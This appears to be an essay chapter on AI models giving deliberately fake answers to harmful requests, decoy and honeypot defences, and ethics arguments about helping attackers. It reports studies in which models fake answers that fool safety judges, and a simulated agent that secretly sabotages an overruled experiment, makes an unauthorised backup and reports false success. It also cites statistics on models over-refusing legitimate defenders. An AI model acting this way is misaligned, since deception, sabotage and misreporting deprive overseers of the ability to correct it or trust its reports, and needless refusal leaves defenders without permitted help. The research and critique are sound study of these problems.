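Some AI models will mislead malicious users although nobody deliberately trained them to. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2026) found that these models respond to harmful requests with material that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or otherwise useless.

Panfilov and colleagues told more than 80 models that they could not be honest, helpful and harmless at once when answering a harmful request. Each model had to choose between faking an answer, refusing and actually complying, and the instructions gave examples and balanced arguments for all three. Many leading models preferred to fake. The preference varied even among models from the same company. Grok 3 rarely chose to fake, while Grok 3 Mini and Grok 4 often did. The researchers found that the differences were not explained by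 the type of training, the ability to reason or a general tendency to lie.

Many models will readily mislead a malicious user when lying is listed as one of their options. Ordinary users don't give models such a list, so these results don't measure how often people receive fake answers in practice.

The researchers instructed models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. They gave these answers to the automated judges that testers use to decide whether an attack on a model has succeeded. The answers fooled every judge that looked only at the answers themselves, including two designed to rate an answer's usefulness separately from whether the model refused. More capable models were not clearly more likely to write false answers, but the ones they wrote were more convincing.

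The fakes were much easier to detect from the model's internal activity. A linear probe is a simple statistical test for a pattern in that activity. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) had already used probes to look for deception. Panfilov and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of honest and dishonest statements about the same facts. In three mid-sized open models, the probes flagged more than 99 percent of the fake answers and fewer than 5 percent of answers to ordinary requests.

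The probes did less well on mathematics problems reworded to sound harmful, where the researchers could check which answers were wrong. They were fairly accurate in larger models but failed in small ones. AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning did about as well as the probes, because models often stated in their reasoning that they meant to deceive. Outside testers who see only the final answers have neither kind of evidence unless the company provides it.

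A probe can reveal that an answer is dishonest, but not what would happen to someone who followed it. Nobody in the study carried out the fake instructions. An error meant to make a project fail safely could still be dangerous if the model's chemistry is wrong.

Fake answers also distort safety tests. If an automated judge mistakes a fake answer for a real one, the model looks more dangerous than it is. In a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, where novices used AI in a laboratory, a model that secretly gave bad advice would make AI look less dangerous. The company might then release the model with weak safeguards, even though the model had the knowledge and might later give it to somebody else. Studies of accuracy after a jailbreak have a similar problem, since a wrong answer might be accidental or deliberate.

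### Training a model to fail uselessly

Developers could instead decide in advance what a model should output when its safeguards fail. Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Training with Honeypots* that a model whose safeguards have failed usually gives correct, usable instructions. They would prefer it to produce something worthless.

One method uses a set of 5,000 worthless answers to harmful requests, which are poor in quality, misleading or nonsensical. Most current automated judges rate these answers as harmful, although they are of little use to people. The developer's existing safety method trains the model to avoid both the worthless answers and real ones, and an extra term in the training objective gives the worthless answers a slight advantage over the real ones. The model should still refuse first, and give a worthless answer only if refusal fails.

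*Training with Honeypots* tests the method on three fairly small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. On one of them, Qwen3 8B, attacks succeeded slightly less often than with the existing defence alone, and human reviewers found the remaining answers less usable and often nonsensical. The paper reports fewer successful attacks and less useful output on average across models, attacks and judges, with no loss on normal tasks.

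This is the most defensible kind of decoy, because an honest user who gets a refusal never sees it. But the training set mixes nonsense with misleading answers, and the two should be kept apart to prevent accidents. The reviewers judged whether someone could use an answer to do what the attacker wanted. An answer can be useless for that purpose and still persuade a novice to do something dangerous. Developers could remove the plausible errors from the set and keep only answers that nobody could act on. Better still, they could train the model to fall back on plainly broken text, which would lose little protection and wouldn't deceive anyone.

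*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) uses deception much earlier, as soon as a conversation starts to look suspicious. It has four AI agents. One delays and answers vaguely, another gives replies that seem helpful but are of no use to the attacker, a third records how the attack develops, and the fourth coordinates the others and decides how strongly to respond.

HoneyTrap was tested with 100 prepared attack conversations on four models that are now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama 3.1. With HoneyTrap, 6 to 14 percent of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model, compared with 11 to 26 percent under the best of four other defences for each model. HoneyTrap also "misled" attackers in 53 to 67 percent of cases, about twice as often as the best alternative.

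That last result doesn't show that decoys displace working instructions, because the attackers were scripts and AI judges decided whether each reply counted as misleading. Nobody measured whether a person would have believed the replies, given up or gone elsewhere. The study has better evidence that decoys waste attackers' resources. With GPT-3.5, attackers used 39 to 62 percent more computing than they did against the other defences. A criminal who runs hundreds of automated conversations at once may hardly notice the increase, though someone with only one evening to spare might.

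HoneyTrap's decoys are supposed to be vague and to contain nothing a user could act on, which makes them safer than subtle errors. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) adds a "bait model" that writes similarly ambiguous decoys and follow-up questions. The system scores each decoy on how attractive it is to an attacker and on whether it gives anyone dangerous information they could use directly. It would also be useful to score what happens if somebody tries to follow the decoy anyway.

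### Why a safe mistake is hard to write

In the ten-step project from the earlier examples, only mistakes in the last four steps hurt anybody. Suppose 1,000 people receive instructions that are correct except for one deliberate error, which is equally likely to be in any step. If they follow the instructions exactly, nobody succeeds, but 400 have accidents.

In the last section, novices who tried alone after a refusal had 41 accidents and 6 successes per 1,000. The decoy would prevent those 6 successes but cause 359 more accidents. It would do less harm than refusal only if the average accident did less than about a sixtieth as much harm as the average success. The ratio could be that low for an attempt at mass murder, but not for a drug laboratory.

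If the model could always place the error in the first six steps, there would be no accidents. To do that, it would have to know which steps were safe to get wrong, and this depends on things it can't see, such as whether the user is working alone or above a nursery, and whether he will notice the fault, improvise a repair and continue. Writing a reliably safe mistake may therefore require a better understanding of the project than writing correct instructions.

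Even an expert could not predict where the result of a wrong answer would end up. The people whom MPTP left unable to move had bought the drug, and the maker's mistake harmed them more than him. A user can also post the wrong answer on a forum, where others will read it without knowing who wrote it or why. Years later, somebody may combine it with correct advice from another source, and the error may no longer stop the project at the start.

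Software offers more room for harmless decoys. A fake password or a program that does nothing leaves the victim's computer as it was. But a deliberate flaw in ransomware's encryption might turn it into a wiper, as VECT's makers did by accident.

Nonsense answers avoid most of these dangers because they give the user nothing to carry out. They also lose most of the benefit claimed for decoys, since a user who recognises nonsense will keep looking, as he would after a refusal. Vague answers fall between nonsense and plausible errors. They contain no false steps, but they leave the user to guess, as partial help does, without the warning that comes with partial help.

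### Honest users receive the decoys too

A model cannot mislead only malicious people, because there is no reliable way to identify them. Suppose a company receives a million requests, 1,000 of them malicious. Its filter catches 90 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. If every flagged request gets a deliberately wrong answer, these answers will go to 900 malicious requests and 9,990 honest ones, or about 11 honest requests for every malicious one.

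If the company refuses every user its filter flags, the honest ones lose an answer and some time. If it sends them plausible errors instead, some will act on what they read. Suppose the filter flags about 10,000 honest users, and the wrong answers stop 10 malicious projects that would have worked after a refusal, each of which would have done 10 units of harm. If one in 100 of the honest users acts on an error and suffers one unit of harm, the total is about 100 units, which cancels the benefit. These numbers are invented, but malicious users are rare enough in most settings that even a good filter would flag many more honest people than malicious ones.

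The errors may also affect some groups more than others. *HoneyRoute* (2026) proposes sending suspicious traffic to a separate decoy model. If the filter that flags this traffic were worse at judging questions in some languages, engineers who used those languages could get worse information than their colleagues, without either group finding out.

In HoneyTrap's own test of honest users, everyday requests still received good answers. But the 100 harmless conversations came from standard collections covering subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and were not chosen to resemble the questions of a toxicologist or a security tester, who would be much more likely to set off the defence. In one example from Li and colleagues, the system's estimated probability that a user is malicious rises from 9 to 34 to 55 percent over three messages, and the third message triggers a strong defensive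 response. If the estimate is accurate, 45 of every 100 users who receive that response at 55 percent are innocent.

A company that relied on decoys would lose one of its main ways of learning whom it had wrongly suspected. People can complain about an unjustified refusal, which lets the company correct its filter, but those who receive a decoy don't know there is anything to complain about.

Once people know that a model sometimes gives deliberately false answers about dangerous subjects, they have reason to doubt its true answers too, which would make its safety advice much less valuable. A home chemist might ignore a correct warning that he is about to poison his children because he assumes it is false and meant only to stop him.

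Lying may also be hard to confine to malicious requests. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante found that models trained to deceive users about chosen topics often became more likely to produce toxic content. That training was meant to harm users, so a defensive version might have milder effects. But Panfilov and colleagues warn that dishonesty towards malicious users could spread to other subjects.

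A company can limit some of these problems by deciding itself when to give false answers. It might send decoys only to accounts that investigators have already linked to serious crime, record every false answer and restrict the decoys to things like fake passwords. The people responsible could then explain and correct their choices. This is closer to an ordinary undercover operation than to a model deciding on its own, mid-conversation, whom to deceive.

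### Rules against secret underperformance

The January 2026 constitution for Claude rejects the policy of misleading malicious users. Besides the ban on deceptive sandbagging described earlier, Anthropic wants Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines all or part of a task. Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", including people with bad intentions, and should not tell even white lies. The constitution does not make honesty an absolute rule, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one.

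Anthropic also objects to deliberately wrong answers because Claude talks to so many people that a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. People will also depend more on what AI systems tell them as the systems become more capable. By default, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. This lets criminals look elsewhere too, but Anthropic is probably right to accept that drawback, because a filter is likely to flag many more honest users than malicious ones.

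The company did not always seem to apply the same standard to its products. The abandoned plan to have Fable 5 secretly weaken some answers would have left users in the position the constitution is supposed to prevent.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains a similar rule. By default, a model should not mislead users, and if it doesn't fully carry out a task, it should say so rather than pass off worse work as its best. OpenAI promises transparency to users of its own consumer products but only encourages outside developers to follow the same general principles. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has published no comparable document for Gemini.

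Lynch and colleagues also tested what models do when they object to their work. In the scenario, a model was the main research agent on a project at a simulated AI company. It had protested that an experiment would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, but its managers had overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times secretly. In the most fully described run, it altered the experiment to have no effect, then reported a routine success. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, by making an unauthorised backup, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

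These were not real incidents, and the researchers had searched for situations that would produce bad behaviour, partly by trying them out on Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. That model remarked in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test. The results therefore can't be used to rank the models or predict how often sabotage happens at work. The case matters for decoys because nobody in the scenario was asking for help with a crime. The model secretly spoiled the work of people with a legitimate job to do because it disapproved of them. If it had refused openly, the team would have known about the disagreement and could have reconsidered or found another way to run the experiment.

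Models can also be inconsistent about whom they oppose. In another simulation, a company founder was keeping a payment to himself secret from his investors. GPT-5.5 helped him conceal it in one run and refused to send the misleading notice in another. In a third, it sent the notice and later warned the investors against it, although he had told it to stop. If models decided for themselves when to give wrong answers, the same person with the same request might get honest help one day and a deliberately wrong answer the next.

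## Whether the danger of bungled attacks can justify better help

If bungled attacks can hurt people more than competent ones, and a helper shouldn't secretly spoil an attacker's work, perhaps the helper should sometimes do the work properly. Suppose an extortionist has broken into a company's network with a program like VECT, which would destroy the large files it locks. He asks an AI model to find the fault. The argument for helping him has four premises:

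1. He will go ahead whatever the model answers.
2. The broken program will hurt the victims more than a working one would.
3. The model can repair it.
4. Someone who can't prevent a harm should reduce it if possible.

If all four are true, the model should repair the program. In the earlier invented example, where victims who paid avoided 80 percent of their loss, an average attack cost $940,000 with the broken program and $780,000 with a working one, so each repair would save $160,000.

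Most people will find the conclusion hard to accept, but replying that nobody should assist criminals doesn't adequately answer the argument. Philosophers have defended principles much like the fourth premise, and doctors sometimes act on it.

### Gentle murder and the procrastinating professor

*The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin, 2023) sets out a puzzle about murder that James Forrester published in 1984. Smith ought not to murder Jones. But a violent murder is worse than a gentle one, so if Smith does murder Jones, he ought to do it gently. Now suppose that Smith does murder Jones. It seems to follow that he ought to murder Jones gently. Murdering gently entails murdering, and under a common rule in the logic of obligation, anyone who ought to do something also ought to do whatever it entails. So Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first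 premise.

Philosophers disagree about which step is wrong. Forrester suspected the last rule. Joaquin argues that the puzzle is badly formulated because obligations apply to instructions, such as "stop", and not to descriptions of what someone does. Theron Pummer, in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), accepts that if a person is not going to refrain from murder, they ought to murder gently, but he denies that we can drop the "if" and conclude that they simply ought to murder gently.

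Pummer's answer defeats one version of the argument for repair. An extortionist who is going to attack ought to use a program that can restore the files, but this doesn't justify his attack or entitle him to anyone's help. Pummer's answer doesn't settle what the helper should do, however, because Smith can decide not to murder Jones, whereas a helper may be unable to stop the extortionist.

In 1986, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter considered how far people should plan around bad behaviour they can predict. In one version of the standard example, somebody asks Professor Procrastinate to review a graduate student's paper. It would be best if she agreed and wrote the review, and worst if she agreed and didn't. If she agreed, she would be able to write it but wouldn't. Jackson and Pargetter, whose view is called actualism, judge each option by what would actually happen if she took it, so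 they think she ought to decline. Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she could do.

Actualism may seem to favour repairing the extortionist's program, but possibilists need not disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), possibilists can accept that a friend should advise Procrastinate to decline the review, because the friend can't make her write it and this advice is the best the friend can do. A helper can't control an extortionist either, so on both views the helper should consider what the extortionist would actually do.

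The argument for repair has a different weakness: it considers too few options. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's distinction between evaluating options and deciding which ones to compare. It also reports Ralph Wedgwood's objection that a person ought not to do an awful act when a better one is available, even if they would otherwise do something worse. Repairing the program may be better than leaving it broken, but a helper might also be able to warn the attacker or help the company protect its files.

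### Saving one child, and a soldier's question

Joe Horton's "all or nothing problem", from 2017, is about people who could do more good than they are willing to do. In his example, two children are in mortal danger, and you can save one or both by sacrificing your arms. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one child seems wrong because you could save both with the same sacrifice. These judgements appear to imply that you should save neither child rather than only one, which is absurd.

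Horton argues that anyone willing to save one child ought to save both, and failing that, ought to save one. Pummer objects that this asks more of generous people than of selfish ones. He prefers to say that if you aren't going to save both, you are permitted to save one. On either view, a researcher who could publish a recovery tool for all of a gang's victims, at some personal risk, shouldn't be discouraged from publishing one that helps only half of them. But saving one child endangers nobody else, while an extortionist can use a repaired program against another company.

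*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2013) discusses a closer case. Chiara Lepora, a doctor, had just given a medical information session in a poor, war-torn country when a young soldier asked whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. She had no doubt that he had a duty not to rape anyone, but his victims would be better off without an infection or an unwanted pregnancy. She later wondered whether she should have said nothing, or lied about condoms in the hope of deterring him.

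Lepora and Goodin argue that contributing to someone else's wrongdoing can be wrong in itself and still be the best thing to do. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary by Joseph Reagle, gives their formula for how much blame the contributor deserves:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A helper who doesn't want the attack to happen shares none of its purpose, so the second part is zero. In the invented example, repairing the ransomware makes the attack about a sixth less bad but raises the helper's contribution from nothing to a substantial one. The helper therefore becomes more blameworthy even if the victim loses less. For Lepora and Goodin, whether the act was right on balance is a separate question that depends on the alternatives.

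Lepora and Goodin also reject the excuse that the wrong would have happened anyway. If four marksmen shoot a prisoner, each can truthfully say that the other three would have killed him. Lepora and Goodin still count every shot as a contribution, because each would have mattered if the other guns had jammed.

Hugo Slim notes in his review of the book that some readers may find this approach too permissive. Henry Shue, in *Complicity and torture* (2017), accepts that complicity can be right when someone can reasonably expect it to reduce the victims' suffering, but stresses that this depends on the facts. Lepora, in *Individual Complicity* (2013), describes the hard case of a doctor whose patient is being tortured, where treatment may meet a real medical need but also make further torture more likely or more effective.

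The advice about condoms gave the soldier no new power over anyone, although it might have removed a fear of disease that was holding him back. But repairing a ransomware program gives an extortionist something to sell and a reason to attack again. The fourth premise may be sound, but it doesn't justify a repair that reduces the harm of one attack and causes others.

### Would the attack really go ahead?

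The first premise is also doubtful. Let g be the chance that the extortionist attacks after a refusal, and r the chance that, if he does, he first finds a competent repair elsewhere. Let B be the harm from an attack with the broken program and C the harm from one with a working program. Finally, let n be the average number of further attacks that the repair makes possible. If he always attacks once after getting help, helping does less harm than refusing only when

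g × ((1 − r) × B + r × C) > (1 + n) × C

The table uses the invented losses of $940,000 for B and $780,000 for C. The last column gives the value of n at which helping stops being better.

| Chance he attacks after a refusal | Chance he then finds a repair elsewhere | Expected loss after a refusal | Loss after a repair, with no further attacks | Further attacks that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
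| 100 percent | 0 | $940,000 | $780,000 | 0.21 |
| 95 percent | 0 | $893,000 | $780,000 | 0.14 |
| 95 percent | 50 percent | $817,000 | $780,000 | 0.05 |
| 80 percent | 0 | $752,000 | $780,000 | Refusing is already better |

Even with no further attacks, helping is better than refusing only if he is more than 83 percent likely to attack after a refusal. If that likelihood is 95 percent, a one in seven chance that he uses the repaired program on one more company is enough to cancel the benefit of helping. Ransomware gangs attack many companies, so the number of further attacks would usually be much higher.

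Two common excuses for helping also conflict. If the extortionist could easily get the repair elsewhere, the model's help spares the victim very little harm. If he couldn't, he may be less likely to attack, particularly once he knows he will have nothing to sell back. The argument is strongest when he can't find anyone else to fix the program but is determined to use it even though he knows it is broken.

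The case for helping is much stronger when the bungled version of an attack would do far more harm than the working one, as may have been true of the Morris worm. If the bungled version would do ten times as much harm, and helping led to no further projects, helping would be better than refusing whenever the project had more than a 10 percent chance of going ahead without help.

But Morris never wanted to crash anyone's computer, so if somebody had warned him, he might well have kept the worm to himself or tested it on a closed network. People with fairly harmless aims have the most to gain from competent help, but they are also the most likely to listen to a warning.

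### Everyone who says the same thing

A person who knew the extortionist well might judge whether he would go ahead. An AI model usually has only his word, and its developer has to choose a policy for everyone who makes the same threat. In the example, if 100 people threatened to attack anyway, a policy of repairing their programs would reduce harm only if at least 83 of them meant it, even if none of them attacked twice. Once people learned that this threat produced working ransomware, many more would make the threat.

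An attacker could also make the second premise true on purpose. He could write a program that destroys files, show it to the model and promise to use a safer version if the model builds one. Threatening more damage would make the case for helping him seem stronger.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, possibilists raise a related objection, that actualism lets people escape obligations merely by having a bad character. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill one today, although he could kill nobody. The argument for repair goes further, since an attacker would also get expert help because of his bad character.

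If a developer never gives in to such threats, attackers gain nothing by making them. But some attackers will not be bluffing, and some of their victims will lose files that a repair would have saved. A government accepts a similar harm when it refuses to pay ransoms.

The argument could still succeed in the unusual case where the attack is almost certain, the attacker can't get the repair elsewhere or reuse it, and nobody can protect the victims more directly. The helper would also need good evidence of all this from someone other than the attacker. A police negotiator might occasionally be in this situation, but a chatbot talking to a stranger almost never is.

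### Clean needles and drug checking

Drug services seem to rely on the same argument when they give people clean needles. They accept that some people will inject drugs even if told not to, and try to protect them from HIV and hepatitis. Drug-checking services test a sample and tell its owner what it contains. Such a service might have warned the Californians who bought opioids contaminated with MPTP, if its staff had known to look for MPTP.

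There is fairly good evidence that needle exchange reduces HIV risk. Aspinall and colleagues (2014) pooled 12 studies and found that people who used these programmes had about a third lower risk of HIV, though the margin of error just included no effect. In the six stronger studies, the risk was 58 percent lower. People who choose to use a programme may be more careful anyway, which could explain part of the difference.

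Harm reduction can also cause harm. Packham (2022) studied new needle exchanges in the United States and found up to 18 percent fewer HIV diagnoses but more opioid deaths. Her result is disputed because other research has generally not found that exchanges increase drug use. Like n in the formula, her study concerns whether making an activity safer leads to more of it.

Studies of drug checking mostly measure what people do with their results. People often throw a drug away or take less of it when a test finds something unexpected, but there is little evidence on whether this prevents deaths.

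If its answers were accurate, an AI model could give similar advice to many people who would never visit a clinic. HRIPBench, a test published in 2025, has 2,160 questions on topics such as safe limits and dangerous drug combinations. The leading models of the time often answered incorrectly, and some of their mistakes could have seriously hurt a user. Newer models have probably improved, but someone who trusts a wrong answer about mixing drugs may die. When an answer is uncertain, the model should state that and direct the person to a drug service or poison centre.

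Even where harm reduction works, it doesn't justify fixing faulty ransomware. The person who receives a clean needle is the one most at risk and can decide whether the protection is worth having. The needle also protects that person's sexual partners and doesn't help anyone attack others. A company targeted by an extortionist hasn't agreed to the risk of a more effective attack. A drug service that wrongly assumes its clients would have injected anyway may make a risky habit somewhat more common, while a model that makes the same mistake about an extortionist has helped create a crime victim.

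### Giving the help to the victims

A helper can often reduce collateral harm without improving the attack. One test is whether the help would be just as useful if it went straight to the victim. Someone who has swallowed a poison needs emergency treatment whether he made it, bought it or drank it by mistake. People near a chemical leak need to get away and call for help, whoever caused it. A company hit by ransomware can use a program that restores its files, but not a better version of the ransomware.

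Responders to an attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) had a chance to improve the criminals' decryptor in this way. According to the official review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the attackers used Conti ransomware in the early hours of May 14, 2021. The HSE switched off all its computer systems, which served 54 acute hospitals and about 4,000 locations, and many staff went back to pen and paper. The Irish government refused to pay a ransom.

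Six days later the gang released a key anyway. The Irish Times' *HSE cyberattack* reported that experts had confirmed the decryption tool worked, but that officials called it "flawed" and "buggy". Using it would probably take weeks, and restoring some systems from backups might be quicker. Officials also worried that the tool contained a hidden way back into the network.

Emsisoft, a security company in New Zealand, offered the health service a free replacement for the criminals' software. It moved the key from that software into a more stable program that officials hoped would work twice as fast. Contractors were still assessing the program when The Irish Times reported on it, so it may have played little or no part in the recovery.

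The key clearly helped. By June 14 the HSE had decrypted about 47 percent of its servers, and by September 21 it had recovered all of them, along with 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. PwC concluded that recovery would very probably have taken much longer without the key. Some data would probably also have been lost for good, because the HSE only periodically copied its backups to offline tape.

This supports the second premise of the argument for repair. Conti's encryption worked well enough that a key could reverse it, and PwC notes that the attack could have been much worse if the ransomware had destroyed data on a large scale. If Conti had had a defect like VECT's, no key or replacement program could have restored the largest files.

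But Emsisoft offered its program to the victim after the attack, and the gang gained nothing it could use against another hospital. The case therefore doesn't show that anyone should help a gang write better ransomware. If a user tells a model that he has locked a hospital's files and now regrets it, the model can likewise urge him to preserve the key and give it to the hospital or the police, without improving his software.

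Better recovery tools may still benefit criminals indirectly by making ransoms easier to collect, since a company has more reason to buy a key when it can count on a fast, reliable program. In Ireland, nobody had to pay for the key. The security source quoted by The Irish Times thought the gang had released it as a gesture of goodwill, hoping the government would then pay to keep stolen data private. The effect is worth watching where victims do pay, but it is a weak reason to leave a hospital with a slow and buggy tool.

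### When models refuse the defenders

Extracting a key from criminals' software requires taking malware apart, so a responder who asks an AI model for help may sound much like an attacker. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests from defenders in a US student competition, where teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests, a figure that includes answers too vague to be useful.

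The models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of other requests. The refusal rate was 43.8 percent for securing a system against attack, 34.3 percent for analysing malware, and zero for reading activity logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 percent.

However, attack vocabulary explains only a small part of the problem. The published percentages imply that about 120 of the requests contained attack words, and that nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests without them. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals little better than chance from a list of attack words and claims of authorization, but much better from a numerical representation of each request's whole meaning. The models seem to have refused requests because they resembled harmful ones overall,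 so removing a few words from a filter would not solve the problem.

Models refused 21.8 percent of defenders' requests that mentioned authorization or the competition, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest. Removing these mentions from the same requests lowered their refusal rate to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate claims of authorization with attackers who lie. The refusal rate was highest, at 50 percent, for requests that combined such a claim with attack words, but judging from the other percentages, there were only about ten of these, so the figure could easily be due to chance.

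In a separate post, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) reports that models were somewhat more willing to help when defenders described damage already under way. This is sensible, since the attack is no longer hypothetical by then. However, the effect disappeared when requests included attack words or a claim of authorization.

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may refuse at different rates. The students could also reword a request and try again, so a refusal may have delayed them by only a minute. An AI agent cleaning up a hacked network might instead skip the refused step and report that it had finished. In a real attack, either delay could give the intruder time to lock more files.

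A model should treat unsupported claims of authorization with caution, for the same reason that it shouldn't assume everyone who threatens to attack anyway will do so. The solution is to verify defenders before they need help. A hospital or security company could prove its identity to the AI company and receive an account that allows malware analysis and recovery work, with records that someone can check afterwards. Its staff would then not have to prove their good intentions to the model during an attack.
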